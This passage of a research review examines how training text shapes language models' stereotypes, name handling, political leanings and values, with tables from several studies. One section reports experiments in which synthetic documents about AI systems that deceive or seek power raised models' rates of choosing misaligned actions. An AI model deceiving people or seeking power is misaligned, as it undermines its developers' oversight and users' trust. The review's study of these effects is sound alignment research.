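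Yahia and colleagues suggest that this happens because stereotypes are frequent co-occurrence patterns, which a model learns along with the rest of the language. They support this with the correlation between stereotype scores and LAMBADA performance across checkpoints, which was between 0.89 and 0.96 for CrowS-Pairs and between 0.80 and 0.91 for StereoSet, depending on which checkpoints they included. But any two scores that rise quickly and then level off during the same training run will correlate strongly, so the correlation shows only that the model learned both early and doesn't establish that one depends on the other.

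The scores didn't rise steadily at first. On pairs about race, Pythia 1B preferred the stereotype 44% of the time before training, 26% at step 64 and 55% at the end. OLMo 2 1B fell from 53% to 43% on the same pairs by step 300 before rising to 59%. This may be because models learn the frequencies of single words before they learn associations. The two sentences in a CrowS-Pairs pair usually differ only in the group they name, so a model that has learned only word frequencies would favour whichever group has the more common name. Yahia and colleagues didn't test this, but *The Birth of Bias* reports something similar. Early in training, a term's count was the only text statistic that predicted its gender bias at all well, and the count became less predictive later.

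### Ten models trained on the same text

If word frequencies fully determined a model's stereotypes, models trained on the same text would have the same stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues tested ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random starting values and the random order of their training data. Their overall scores were similar, ranging from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet.

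Scores for individual types of stereotype varied much more. Scores on physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points, equivalent to 14 of the 72 sentence pairs. Scores on disability ranged from 65% to 77%, and scores on age from 37% to 48%. Small categories are noisier, but scores on nationality, which has 216 pairs, still varied by 9 points.

The corpus can't explain these differences, since all ten models learned from the same one. Developers also can't easily use the differences to choose a fairer model, because the model closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs wasn't the closest on StereoSet, and the order of the ten models kept changing during training.

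### Twenty-five training corpora

The researchers also compared 25 DataDecide models that had the same design but different training text. Each had about a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training. The models scored between 52.0% and 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and between 59.4% and 63.7% on StereoSet.

That is only somewhat more variation than among the ten Pythia models, which shared a corpus. The standard deviation on CrowS-Pairs was 1.77 points, compared with 1.21 for the Pythia models. On StereoSet it was 1.14, compared with 0.84. If random numbers matter as much for these models as for the smaller Pythia ones, they could account for about half of the variance between corpora. Since each corpus produced only one of the models tested, the study can't separate the effect of any particular corpus from that of the random numbers.

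Five of the models form a natural experiment in frequency, because their developers mixed two corpora, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, in different proportions.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

On StereoSet, the mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scores higher than either corpus alone, whereas a simple frequency account predicts a score between the two. Yahia and colleagues emphasize this result, but CrowS-Pairs scores rise at every step, as the frequency account predicts. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points either way, so chance could explain the StereoSet peak and some of the regularity on CrowS-Pairs.

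Removing a source from Dolma 1.7 also had mixed effects. Without Reddit, gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests. Removing FLAN, a collection of example tasks and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score from 56.2% to 55.3% but raised the score for physical appearance. Across the four models with a source removed, overall scores changed by at most 1.5 points on either test, which is small enough for different random numbers to produce.

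Filtering for quality sometimes changed scores more. Training on only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus, a mix of Falcon and Common Crawl text, and lowered it by 1.9 for DCLM-Baseline. The lowest score of all, 52.0%, came from a model trained on the 3% of DCLM-Baseline ranked highest by another classifier, designed to find educational pages. That is 7 points below the score for unfiltered DCLM-Baseline, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. On StereoSet, the same filter lowered the score by only 2 points.

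The choice of text can therefore matter, but these results don't show that association gaps are the reason. Yahia and colleagues calculated PMI for the corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia, not for each of the 25 corpora. A direct test would compare two corpora and check whether the models' preferences differ most on the sentence pairs whose association gaps differ most.

### Stereotypes after post-training

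Post-training hardly changed the overall CrowS-Pairs score of OLMo 2 1B, which was 59.8% at the end of mid-training and 59.7% in the final assistant. Scores for individual categories changed more, with nationality rising from 53% to 58% and race falling from 60% to 56%.

A stable score could hide a change in how the model arrives at its answers. To check, the researchers used activation patching, a method that copies internal values from one run of a model into another. It has three steps:

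1. Run the model normally on a pair of sentences and record its internal values.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the group, such as "Italy", which weakens the preference for the stereotype.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the original internal values, and measure how much of the lost preference returns.

Yahia and colleagues did this for OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then restored values from the base model in the assistant, and values from the assistant in the base model. At the first layer, where the model processes the group's name, a value from the other model worked almost exactly as well as the model's own. The recovered share differed by at most 0.024, where 1 is full recovery. They conclude that post-training preserves the internal representation of stereotypes, and that removing the stereotypes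 requires changes during pre-training.

The result is less surprising because post-training had hardly changed these models. The median cosine similarity between the weights of a base model and those of its assistant was 0.987 for Llama, 0.995 for OLMo 2 and 0.9999 for Qwen, where 1 is the maximum. A larger model with much heavier post-training could differ more from its base model. The tests also measured the probability of finished sentences, and an assistant can assign a higher probability to a sentence that calls Italians "lazy" than to one with a different word, without ever describing Italians that way to a user.

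The noisy runs also provide evidence about how much the preference for stereotypes depends on the group itself. In the OLMo 2 base model, the average preference for gender stereotypes was 0.241, measured as a difference in log-probability per token. Adding noise to the words that identify the group lowered it by 0.096, or 40%. Across the four base models the researchers tested this way, the noise removed between 29% of the preference (for gender in Pythia) and 85% (for race in Qwen).

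So a large part of the preference often remained even when the model had little information about whom the sentence described. Some of this could come from other clues, such as pronouns, or from noise too weak to hide the group completely. But it could also remain if the model gives some words a higher probability than others regardless of the group, as Pikuliak and colleagues found when they replaced the stereotyped groups with control groups. Any part of a stereotype score that doesn't depend on the group can't be explained by an association with that group.

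### Rare names and how models split them

A person's name is a useful test case because it can affect how a model treats them even when the text doesn't mention their race or sex. Early work focused on how rare a name is. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Wolfe and Caliskan as evidence that language models represent rarer names less reliably. A rare name appears in few passages, so each one strongly influences what the model learns about it.

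Rarity also affects how a model processes a name. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually keep common names whole and break up rare ones. For example, "Emily" may be one token while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee", pieces that also occur in other words. Nayeem and Rafiei checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12, and 23,095 were a single token in at least one.

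Among 7,469 of the more common names, 50% of male names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 26% of female names. So were 47% of names typical of White voters and 18% of names typical of Black voters. Name frequency and length explained only some of these gaps. After adjusting for both, the odds of being a single token were 3.4 times as high for male names as for female names, and 0.42 times as high for names typical of Black voters as for names typical of White voters.

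However, the adjustment uses the number of Florida voters with each name, whereas developers build tokenizers from text. If people write about men more than about women with equally common names, male names will be single tokens more often for that reason alone. Some male names, such as Mark and Grant, are also ordinary words. The remaining gap may therefore partly reflect how often the names appear in text.

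The researchers then tested whether the difference affects how a model assesses people. They made 200 pairs of names matched for race, sex, frequency and length, in which one name was a single token and the other was two or three. They put these names in prompts about a fellowship, a job, a medical assessment and a loan. Halfway through the model's processing, they read off the probabilities of adjectives and calculated a score as their weighted sum. For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. If 5 percentage points of probability shift from "promising" to "excellent", the score rises by 0.05 × (5.00 − 0.94), or about 0.20.

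Scores differed systematically between single-token and split names in all eight combinations of race and sex, and the differences carried over to names not used to set up the test. Nayeem and Rafiei don't conclude that splitting a name causes the difference, because they couldn't observe how often each name appeared in the training text. The experiment does show a problem for audits that change only the name, since two names can match in race, sex and popularity but still be tokenized differently.

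Swapping names of the same sex can change a model's answers. In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) asked four older models to work out whom a pronoun referred to in 1,002 passages from fiction. They swapped names within each sex, such as Tom and Herbert, and separately swapped the sexes. All four models were less consistent when the sexes changed than when only the names did. Subtracting the second inconsistency from the first separates the effect of gender from the effect of a particular name, which comparing one male name with one female name can't do.

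### Choosing between two names

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked five small open models which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025." They wrote 30 sentences that didn't mention the person's sex and drew names from the 500 most common American baby names for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the comparisons paired names of the same sex from different decades, and the other half paired a male and a female name from the same decade. They randomized the order of the two names. Each model gave 60,000 answers.

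The order of the names influenced the answer most. Depending on the language model, the first name's odds of being chosen were between 2.5 and 22 times the second's. A statistical model estimated how much each attribute of a name changed its odds of being chosen. The table gives the coefficients as odds ratios, so 1.5 means the odds rise by half and a figure below 1 means they fall.

| Model | First in order | Female | Older (1980s) | More popular | More typically White |
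|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 22.1 | 1.55 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 10.5 | 1.63 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 2 | 4.8 | 1.78 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| Mistral | 3.3 | 2.20 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3 | 2.5 | 1.28 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.94 |

Bhetwal and colleagues rank gender as the largest bias after order, followed by age, popularity and race. Gender comes first in four of the five models, and race has the smallest or nearly the smallest effect in most of them. The direction of the race effect also differs between models, and Gemma and Llama very slightly disfavor typically White names. Age and popularity have effects of similar size, though popularity has the larger effect in Mistral. The ranking is rough because sex has two values in the data while popularity and race vary by degree, so the size of an effect depends on the scale used.

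A strong order effect can make a model's other leanings hard to see in its answers. With odds of 22 to 1 for the first name, Phi-3.5 would choose the second about 4% of the time. Multiplying the second name's odds by 1.79, the effect of popularity, would increase this to about 7.5%. The same change would matter much more in a model that started near even odds. An employer who used Phi-3.5 and always listed candidates in the same order would get results that depended mostly on the order.

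The study measures popularity by the number of American babies given a name, which isn't the same as how often the name appears in a corpus. All the names are common by ordinary standards, so the study provides little evidence about the rare names that worried earlier researchers. Tokenizers are less likely to split common names, which could explain why the number of tokens in a name made no visible difference to these models' choices.

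The preference for older names could be related to text frequency, because a name from the 1980s has had thirty more years to appear in writing. But many of the sentences describe adults, such as someone with a 401(k) retirement account or someone going to a 20th high school reunion. Choosing a 1980s name for these people is a sensible guess about their age, so it would be odd to call it prejudice.

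The preference for female names is harder to explain by frequency. If the tokenizer results reflect more writing about men, a model that followed raw counts should lean towards male names, yet all five models leaned towards female ones. Their choices also depended on the sentence. "_ recently got in a fight with a spouse" moved choices further towards female names than the average sentence did, and Mistral was more likely to pick an older name for a director managing ten teams. An association between a type of person and a situation could predict such differences, but a count of names can't, because a name's count is the same whichever sentence it appears in.

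### When a frequent name is also an ordinary word

Frequency doesn't always help a model recognise a name. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, collected 58,086 names of people, places, foods and other things from Arab and Western cultures, in both Arabic and English. They asked models to pick out the name from a passage, and used mC4, a large public web corpus, to estimate how often each name appears in training text.

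Models did best on names with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 appearances. They did worse on names with fewer than ten, as expected from earlier work on rare names, but also on names with more than a million. The drop for names above a million was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

The main reason seems to be that many common Arabic names are also ordinary words. The dish *makloube* is spelled the same as the Arabic adjective for "flipped", so a model can miss the dish in an Arabic sentence but find it in the English translation. Among frequent Arab place names, the largest models reached about 70% accuracy on those with another meaning and nearly 90% on the rest. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on the frequent place names of some countries where such double meanings are common.

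Other languages that use Arabic script, such as Farsi and Urdu, add to the problem. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane looks like the Farsi word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab names whose spellings appeared more often in text in these languages.

Accuracy was lowest for names that were a single token, especially if they had another meaning. A single token is therefore not clearly an advantage. It gives a name its own vector, but if the name is also an everyday word, the model has to use that vector for both meanings.

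These findings help explain why models can seem to favour Western culture in Arabic. Llama 3.3 70B found 96% of Western place names in Arabic text but only 81% of Arab ones, compared with 99.9% and 98.6% in English. For women's names in Arabic, it found 77% of Western ones and 63% of Arab ones, a gap that disappeared in English. A Western name written in Arabic letters seldom has a second meaning, so it is easier to identify.

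The count of a word is therefore a poor measure of how often people write about the thing it names. The spelling of *makloube* might appear a million times but refer to the dish only a few thousand times. Naous and Xu tested whether models recognise names, not how models judge people with those names, and they leave stereotypes to later work. An English name such as Grace could pick up pleasant associations from the noun in a similar way, but their experiments don't test this.

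### What associations explain that counts do not

The amount of text in a language also has no clear relationship with how many stereotypes models produce in it. *StereoTales* (2026) compared the harmful stereotypes that 23 models produced in ten languages with each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Neither the number of different stereotypes nor the total number of times models produced them correlated significantly with that share. With only ten languages, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The people who rated the stereotypes for harm were in the UK and may have missed some that matter elsewhere.

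Word and name frequencies can explain why a model favours a common word whoever the sentence is about, or why it handles a rare name badly, but not why it connects one group with laziness and another with diligence. Association gaps can explain those connections. Using partial correlations, Yahia and colleagues found that these gaps predict some of a model's preferences even after controlling for word frequency.

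Direct co-occurrence still leaves much unexplained. In *The Birth of Bias*, the model's gender bias came to correlate with labour statistics at about 0.40, somewhat higher than the 0.33 for PMI with male and female words. The model could learn about labour statistics only through text, and the researchers couldn't identify which property of the text carried the information. The information may come from indirect associations, like those that kept the months in order after Karkada and colleagues removed every direct co-occurrence between them. Writers can mention an occupation alongside tools, clothes and workplaces that they connect with men or women, even if they rarely put the occupation next to "he" or "she".

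## Experiments that change the training text

A model can match a corpus it never learned from, as GPT-4o may have done, so researchers test for cause by changing the training text. They train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one learns from altered text. If the copies differ by more than chance would produce, the alteration caused the difference.

Changing the training text can show the effect of a single feature only if everything else stays the same. The 25 corpora in the previous section differed in topics, sources and style, so nobody can trace a difference between two of those models to one feature of the text.

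Full-scale experiments are rare because they take so much computing power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) needed about 20,000 hours on H100s, which are high-end graphics processors, to train each 6.9-billion-parameter model. That is more than two years on a single processor. A comparison needs at least two such runs, and several more to measure how the random numbers used in training affect the results. Most researchers therefore repeat only the last part of pre-training, or take a finished model and train it further on a small new corpus.

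### Changing masculine pronouns to feminine ones

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the last 21 billion tokens (7%) of the Pythia models' pre-training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, but otherwise the same text in the same order. They could do this, starting from saved copies of the models, because the developers had published 154 copies of each model and the training text in its exact order. They ran the experiment on models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion model, they also ran a version that repeated the last 63 billion tokens (21%).

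They measured the effect with WinoBias, a test of how models link pronouns to occupations. In one item, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the test compares the probabilities the model gives to "him" and "her" as replacements for "the librarian". The score is the share of items on which the stereotyped pronoun gets the higher probability, so 0.5 is supposed to mean no leaning.

The altered text lowered this score at all four model sizes. The largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. On the gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotypes also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started with stronger stereotypes. Biderman and colleagues plot these scores but don't give the exact values. The models' ability to predict the last word of a passage barely declined, so they hadn't just become worse at English.

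The experiment shows that pronoun frequency affects a model's gender bias, but it changes two kinds of frequency at once. Replacing "he" with "she" weakens the association between "mover" and "he", and it also makes "she" far more common overall. A model that had learned only that "she" is common would answer "her" to every question. It would score 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of male- and female-stereotyped occupations, and so look unbiased. A general preference for "her" could therefore explain a fall towards 0.5, but not the largest model's fall below 0.5, unless the test had more male-stereotyped items.

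*Rewriting History* (2025) ran a more precise version on a newer family of models at intermediate stages of pre-training. It swapped the gender of pronouns only in documents that mention stereotyped professions. Bias fell for both male- and female-stereotyped professions. A general preference for "she" would have reduced bias for the male-stereotyped professions but increased it for the female-stereotyped ones, so this result is better evidence that associations between words affect what a model prefers.

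### Partisan news and social media

Simple substitution works for pronouns, but it can't turn a left-wing article into a right-wing one. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) instead trained two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further on partisan text. They built six corpora of similar size, three from news sites and three from Reddit, with one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing corpus from each source. The "centrist" Reddit text came from communities that weren't about politics. They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, to test the effect of ordinary partisan writing. Other researchers have since used the same method with Chinese state news.

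The researchers then gave each model the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of writing answers, so they prompted it with "I ___ with this statement" and compared the total probability it assigned to words such as "agree" and "support" with the total for words such as "disagree" and "oppose".

Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. The largest reported change came from left-wing Reddit, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most changes were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and its economic score by 0.61, while news text moved them by 0.64 and 0.90. Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit and news text had different effects because Reddit users argue more about social questions and newspapers report more on the economy. That would fit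 the frequency account, but they didn't count the topics in their corpora.

The researchers also split the training text at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump became president. Most models moved further from the centre after training on the later text. The direction was sometimes unexpected. For example, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on later posts from right-wing Reddit than after training on earlier ones.

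Training on more partisan text, and for more passes through it, didn't produce extreme models. Economic scores stayed near the centre, and social scores never came close to 10 or −10. This is consistent with the frequency account, because the cross-entropy loss penalises a model for exaggerating how common the majority view is in its corpus.

To see whether the leanings affected practical tasks, the researchers trained the original RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. All five learned from the same labelled examples. The partisan versions had these scores for detecting hate speech, by the group it targeted:

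| Further training on | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Women | Men | White people | Christians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.1 | 87.7 |
| Right-wing news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 87.7 |

The models trained on left-wing text were slightly better at recognising hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues also conclude that right-wing text helps models recognise hate speech against men and white people. The scores for hate speech against white people support this, though the gaps are small. For hate speech against men, the model trained on right-wing news scored highest, but the one trained on right-wing Reddit text scored lowest.

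For misinformation, overall accuracy was 88.8% for the original model, 88.6% after training on left-wing news and 86.0% after training on right-wing Reddit. The partisan models were more likely to flag false claims from the other side. For example, both right-wing versions accepted a false claim by Trump about record crime, and both left-wing versions accepted one by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint. The researchers chose these two examples as illustrations, but the pattern across news outlets was similar. Training on partisan text can affect a task even when nobody asks for the model's opinion.

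### Sentences that begin "We are" and "They are"

People tend to favour their own group and distrust others, even when the division is arbitrary. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2023), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues tested 56 language models for this tendency. They had each model write 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", then used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

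The results are odds ratios, adjusted for sentence length and vocabulary variety. Across the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high after "We are" as after "They are". If 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of the "We are" sentences would be. The odds of a negative sentence were 2.15 times as high after "They are" as after "We are". Sentences written by people in four web corpora showed the same pattern, with ratios of 1.68 and 1.69.

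This resemblance is only a correlation, so the researchers trained models from three families (GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ) further on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. This fine-tuning was ordinary next-token prediction on new text. After it, the models' ratio for praise of "we" rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and their ratio for hostility to "they" rose from 1.82 to 6.50.

Tweets differ from other text in many ways besides partisanship, and the first experiment did not compare them with non-political tweets. A second experiment comes closer to identifying the cause. The researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 on the tweets again after deleting some or all of the positive sentences about "we", the negative sentences about "they", or both. When they deleted all the sentences of both kinds, the bias returned to about its original level or fell below it. The model's leaning toward praising "we"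 nearly disappeared.

Deleting half of these sentences made surprisingly little difference. If a share *p* of sentences about "we" is positive, removing half of the positive ones halves the odds exactly:

$$\frac{p/2}{1-p}=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model that learned its associations with "we" only by matching these sentences should therefore show half the odds ratio. Hu and colleagues found that the bias fell only slightly, possibly because partisan tweets contain plenty of hostility without the word "they", such as insults aimed at a party by name, and the model learned from those too. The software that chose which sentences to delete may also have missed some. Deleting sentences shortens the training text, and the experiment had no version with an equal number of random sentences removed, so part of the effect of full removal could come from the shorter text.

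The same leaning appears in logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's sentences had ratios of 1.71 for praise of "we" and 1.40 for hostility to "they". Its users' sentences had higher ratios, 2.17 and 2.20.

### When film reviews change a political score

An experiment by Kamal and colleagues seems to contradict those of Feng and Hu. As well as varying the wording of the Political Compass Test, they fine-tuned their four models on eight datasets. For each of four tasks, they paired a neutral dataset with a political one:

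| Task | Neutral text | Political text |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled left, right or centre |
| Conversation | General conversations | Voters discussing politics with language models |
| Question answering | Mathematics | Political questions and answers |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | Political news |

Training on neutral text significantly changed 26 of the 32 political scores measured (four tasks, four models, two scores each), compared with 24 after training on political text. Mistral's economic score moved by 4.28 points after training on summaries of scientific papers and by 2.36 after training on summaries of political news. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the data made no distinct difference.

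Their own figures only partly support this conclusion. Counting how often each kind of text changes a score ignores how far and in which direction the score moves. Film reviews moved Gemma's social score by 0.35 points, while news articles moved it 2.00 points in the opposite direction. When the researchers compared the neutral and political versions of each model, the social scores differed significantly in at least 13 of 16 cases. Content of some kind clearly mattered, but the paired datasets also differ in length, format and style, so the political content may not have caused these differences.

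The test itself most likely caused the changes after training on neutral text. Training on film reviews or mathematics can alter how a model follows instructions or how readily it agrees, and the Political Compass Test registers any such change as a change in political position. The researchers had to discard about 6% of the planned tests because some fine-tuned models couldn't answer every question.

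The training may also have been too light for political content to have a consistent effect. The researchers used a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Light training can't explain why neutral text moved the scores, but it could explain why political text moved them only slightly more.

Most of this experiment doesn't test the frequency account, which predicts that a model will move towards the side that is more common in its training text. A mix of news articles from the left, right and centre doesn't imply a particular direction. The political conversations come closest to a fair test because, as Kamal and colleagues note, they reduced voters' support for the right. Training on them moved Gemma's social score one way and the other three models' scores the other way, which is hard to explain by the leaning of the text.

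The result also weakens the evidence from Feng and colleagues, who used the same questionnaire. If neutral text can move some social scores by more than 2 points, an average change of 0.64 or 1.60 after partisan text is less convincing. In their study, scores generally moved in the political direction of the corpus, and the partisan versions behaved differently on tasks other than the questionnaire. Both findings are better evidence than the size of the changes.

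### Adding text about values during pre-training

The experiments described so far altered the end of pre-training or added text after it. Tice and colleagues instead trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They tested whether stories and articles about AI systems affect how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant.

The first model was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text with most text about AI filtered out. The third was trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, written by other models, about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against their developers' intentions. For the fourth, the added documents were about AI systems that face the same temptations but behave well. The added documents made up about 1% of the corpus.

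To test the models, the researchers described situations and offered two actions, one of them "misaligned", meaning the deceptive or power-seeking choice. They wrote 2,671 questions based on articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. Another 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
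|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The fourth model's result is the clearest evidence so far that adding a small amount of text to pre-training can change a value-laden leaning. The change extended to situations that the added documents didn't cover, so the model had learned more than a set of answers.

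Simple counting doesn't explain the size of the effect, though. Suppose the models chose bad actions in proportion to the bad behaviour in the relevant text, and ordinary text contained 45 units of bad behaviour for every 55 of good. Adding about 12 units of bad behaviour would raise the bad share to 51%, as observed. Adding 12 units of good behaviour instead would lower it only to 40%, but the observed share was 9%. Many of the good documents describe an AI system that considers the bad action and explains why it chose otherwise. The models may have learned to recognise such a choice, which would have a larger effect than a few more examples of good conduct.

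All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

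*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) examines that possibility more systematically. It describes a series of billion-parameter models trained with the same amount of clean text but different amounts of text from the abusive forum 4chan, which makes up 0% to 25% of the corpus in steps of 5 percentage points. By contrast, Tice and colleagues used only one amount of each kind of text throughout pre-training, with one training run for each, so they couldn't measure how the effect grows with the amount or how much of it is chance.

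Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, generated about 3,000 documents that deliberately place concern for animals alongside good results, such as greater efficiency or innovation. The documents never state that anyone ought to care about animals. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on them scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and compassionate answers.

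That comparison doesn't fairly test documents against answers, because the first model learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. In a separate experiment, the researchers used a better control, a model trained on similar documents about urban density. It scored 45%, compared with 56% for the model trained on animal documents. The model trained on animal documents also showed more compassion towards people, whom its documents never mentioned.

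The judge could have inflated the scores, because the same version of Gemini wrote the documents and graded the answers. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh had other models write the documents from the same templates, the scores were 8 to 9 points lower. Gemini's documents may have been better, or Gemini may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing.

Their experiment also gives some evidence that it matters whom a text describes. One set of documents attributed compassion for animals to AI assistants, while another praised compassion without mentioning AI. The first set had a larger effect on the model's answers, although both contained 5,400 documents. Counting only the words about compassion wouldn't predict this difference.

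### Dose, timing and model size

A small amount of text late in training can have as much influence as a large amount spread throughout. Tice and colleagues added their documents about good behaviour only in the last 1% of training before post-training, using 500 million tokens of synthetic text, about a tenth of the original amount. Before post-training, adding the documents late had a larger effect than adding them early. After post-training, the models chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time with the late addition and 13.2% with documents throughout. The Pythia experiment also altered only late text, when each training step changes a model less than earlier steps do.

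Further training can also undo an effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained both models on ordinary instructions and answers that had nothing to do with animals. After 2,500 of these, the advantage of the animal documents over the questions and answers had shrunk from 36 points to 6, and after 5,000 it was no longer significant.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of doses, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers that follow a charter with fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew. They then taught all the models the task with 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice, and tested them on cases in which the principles led to different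 choices.

When trained on 190 million tokens of documents, the charter version of a 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter 90% of the time, while the other version chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both versions saw identical examples, so the documents determined which principle each one learned from them. After the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents, the charter version followed the charter 13% of the time, and the other version chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

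A few direct demonstrations thus outweighed a vast number of tokens, which token counts alone can't explain. When the researchers asked the charter model about its principles, its answers endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a questionnaire would have missed the change. The principles of an invented world have no support in the rest of the corpus, whereas opinions about immigration or welfare appear in millions of documents and may be harder to displace.

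These results are compatible with the persistence that Tice and colleagues found. Their models had been trained on billions of tokens of relevant text, and the later conversations rarely covered the situations in the test. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model that was already an assistant on about 5 million tokens. They suspect that adding the text after assistant training made the effect easier to erase.

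Evidence on model size is less consistent. Changing the pronouns had a greater effect on the larger Pythia models. In *Rewriting History*, the reduction was greatest in the model with a billion parameters, which also had the strongest bias to begin with. Baines and colleagues' documents had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters at any dose they tried, up to 50 million tokens, but they did affect models with 12 billion or more. Their 110-billion-parameter model, much larger than the others, received the new text only after ordinary pre-training. None of these experiments altered the main pre-training corpus of a model close in size to today's leading assistants.

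## State-controlled news followed from web data to chatbots

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) uses six linked studies to trace state-controlled news from a public web corpus to the answers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This approach does not require retraining a leading commercial chatbot on altered text, which outside researchers cannot do. The first five studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

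The text is news that the Chinese state writes or selects. The central government sends some articles to newspapers as scripts, and earlier research had traced 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 to them. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas and carries approved news. They call both kinds "state-coordinated media".

### State wording in an open web corpus

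Study 1 looked for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl. The researchers compared sequences of five words in the state articles with those in about 189 million Chinese documents. If no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity of two documents is

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{shared sequences}}{\sqrt{n_1\,n_2}}$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of sequences in each. A news article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 that share 120 of them have a similarity of 120/√(400 × 900), or 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked pairs with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other put it at 95%.

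About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that named certain political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3.3% and 24%. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The overlap is therefore concentrated in the subjects that the state controls most closely, and isn't simply a feature of written Chinese.

Waight and colleagues point out that the news matches are 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. However, they identified the news matches by shared wording and the Wikipedia documents by web address. When they also used shared wording for Wikipedia, 0.13% of documents matched, which makes the ratio about 12.

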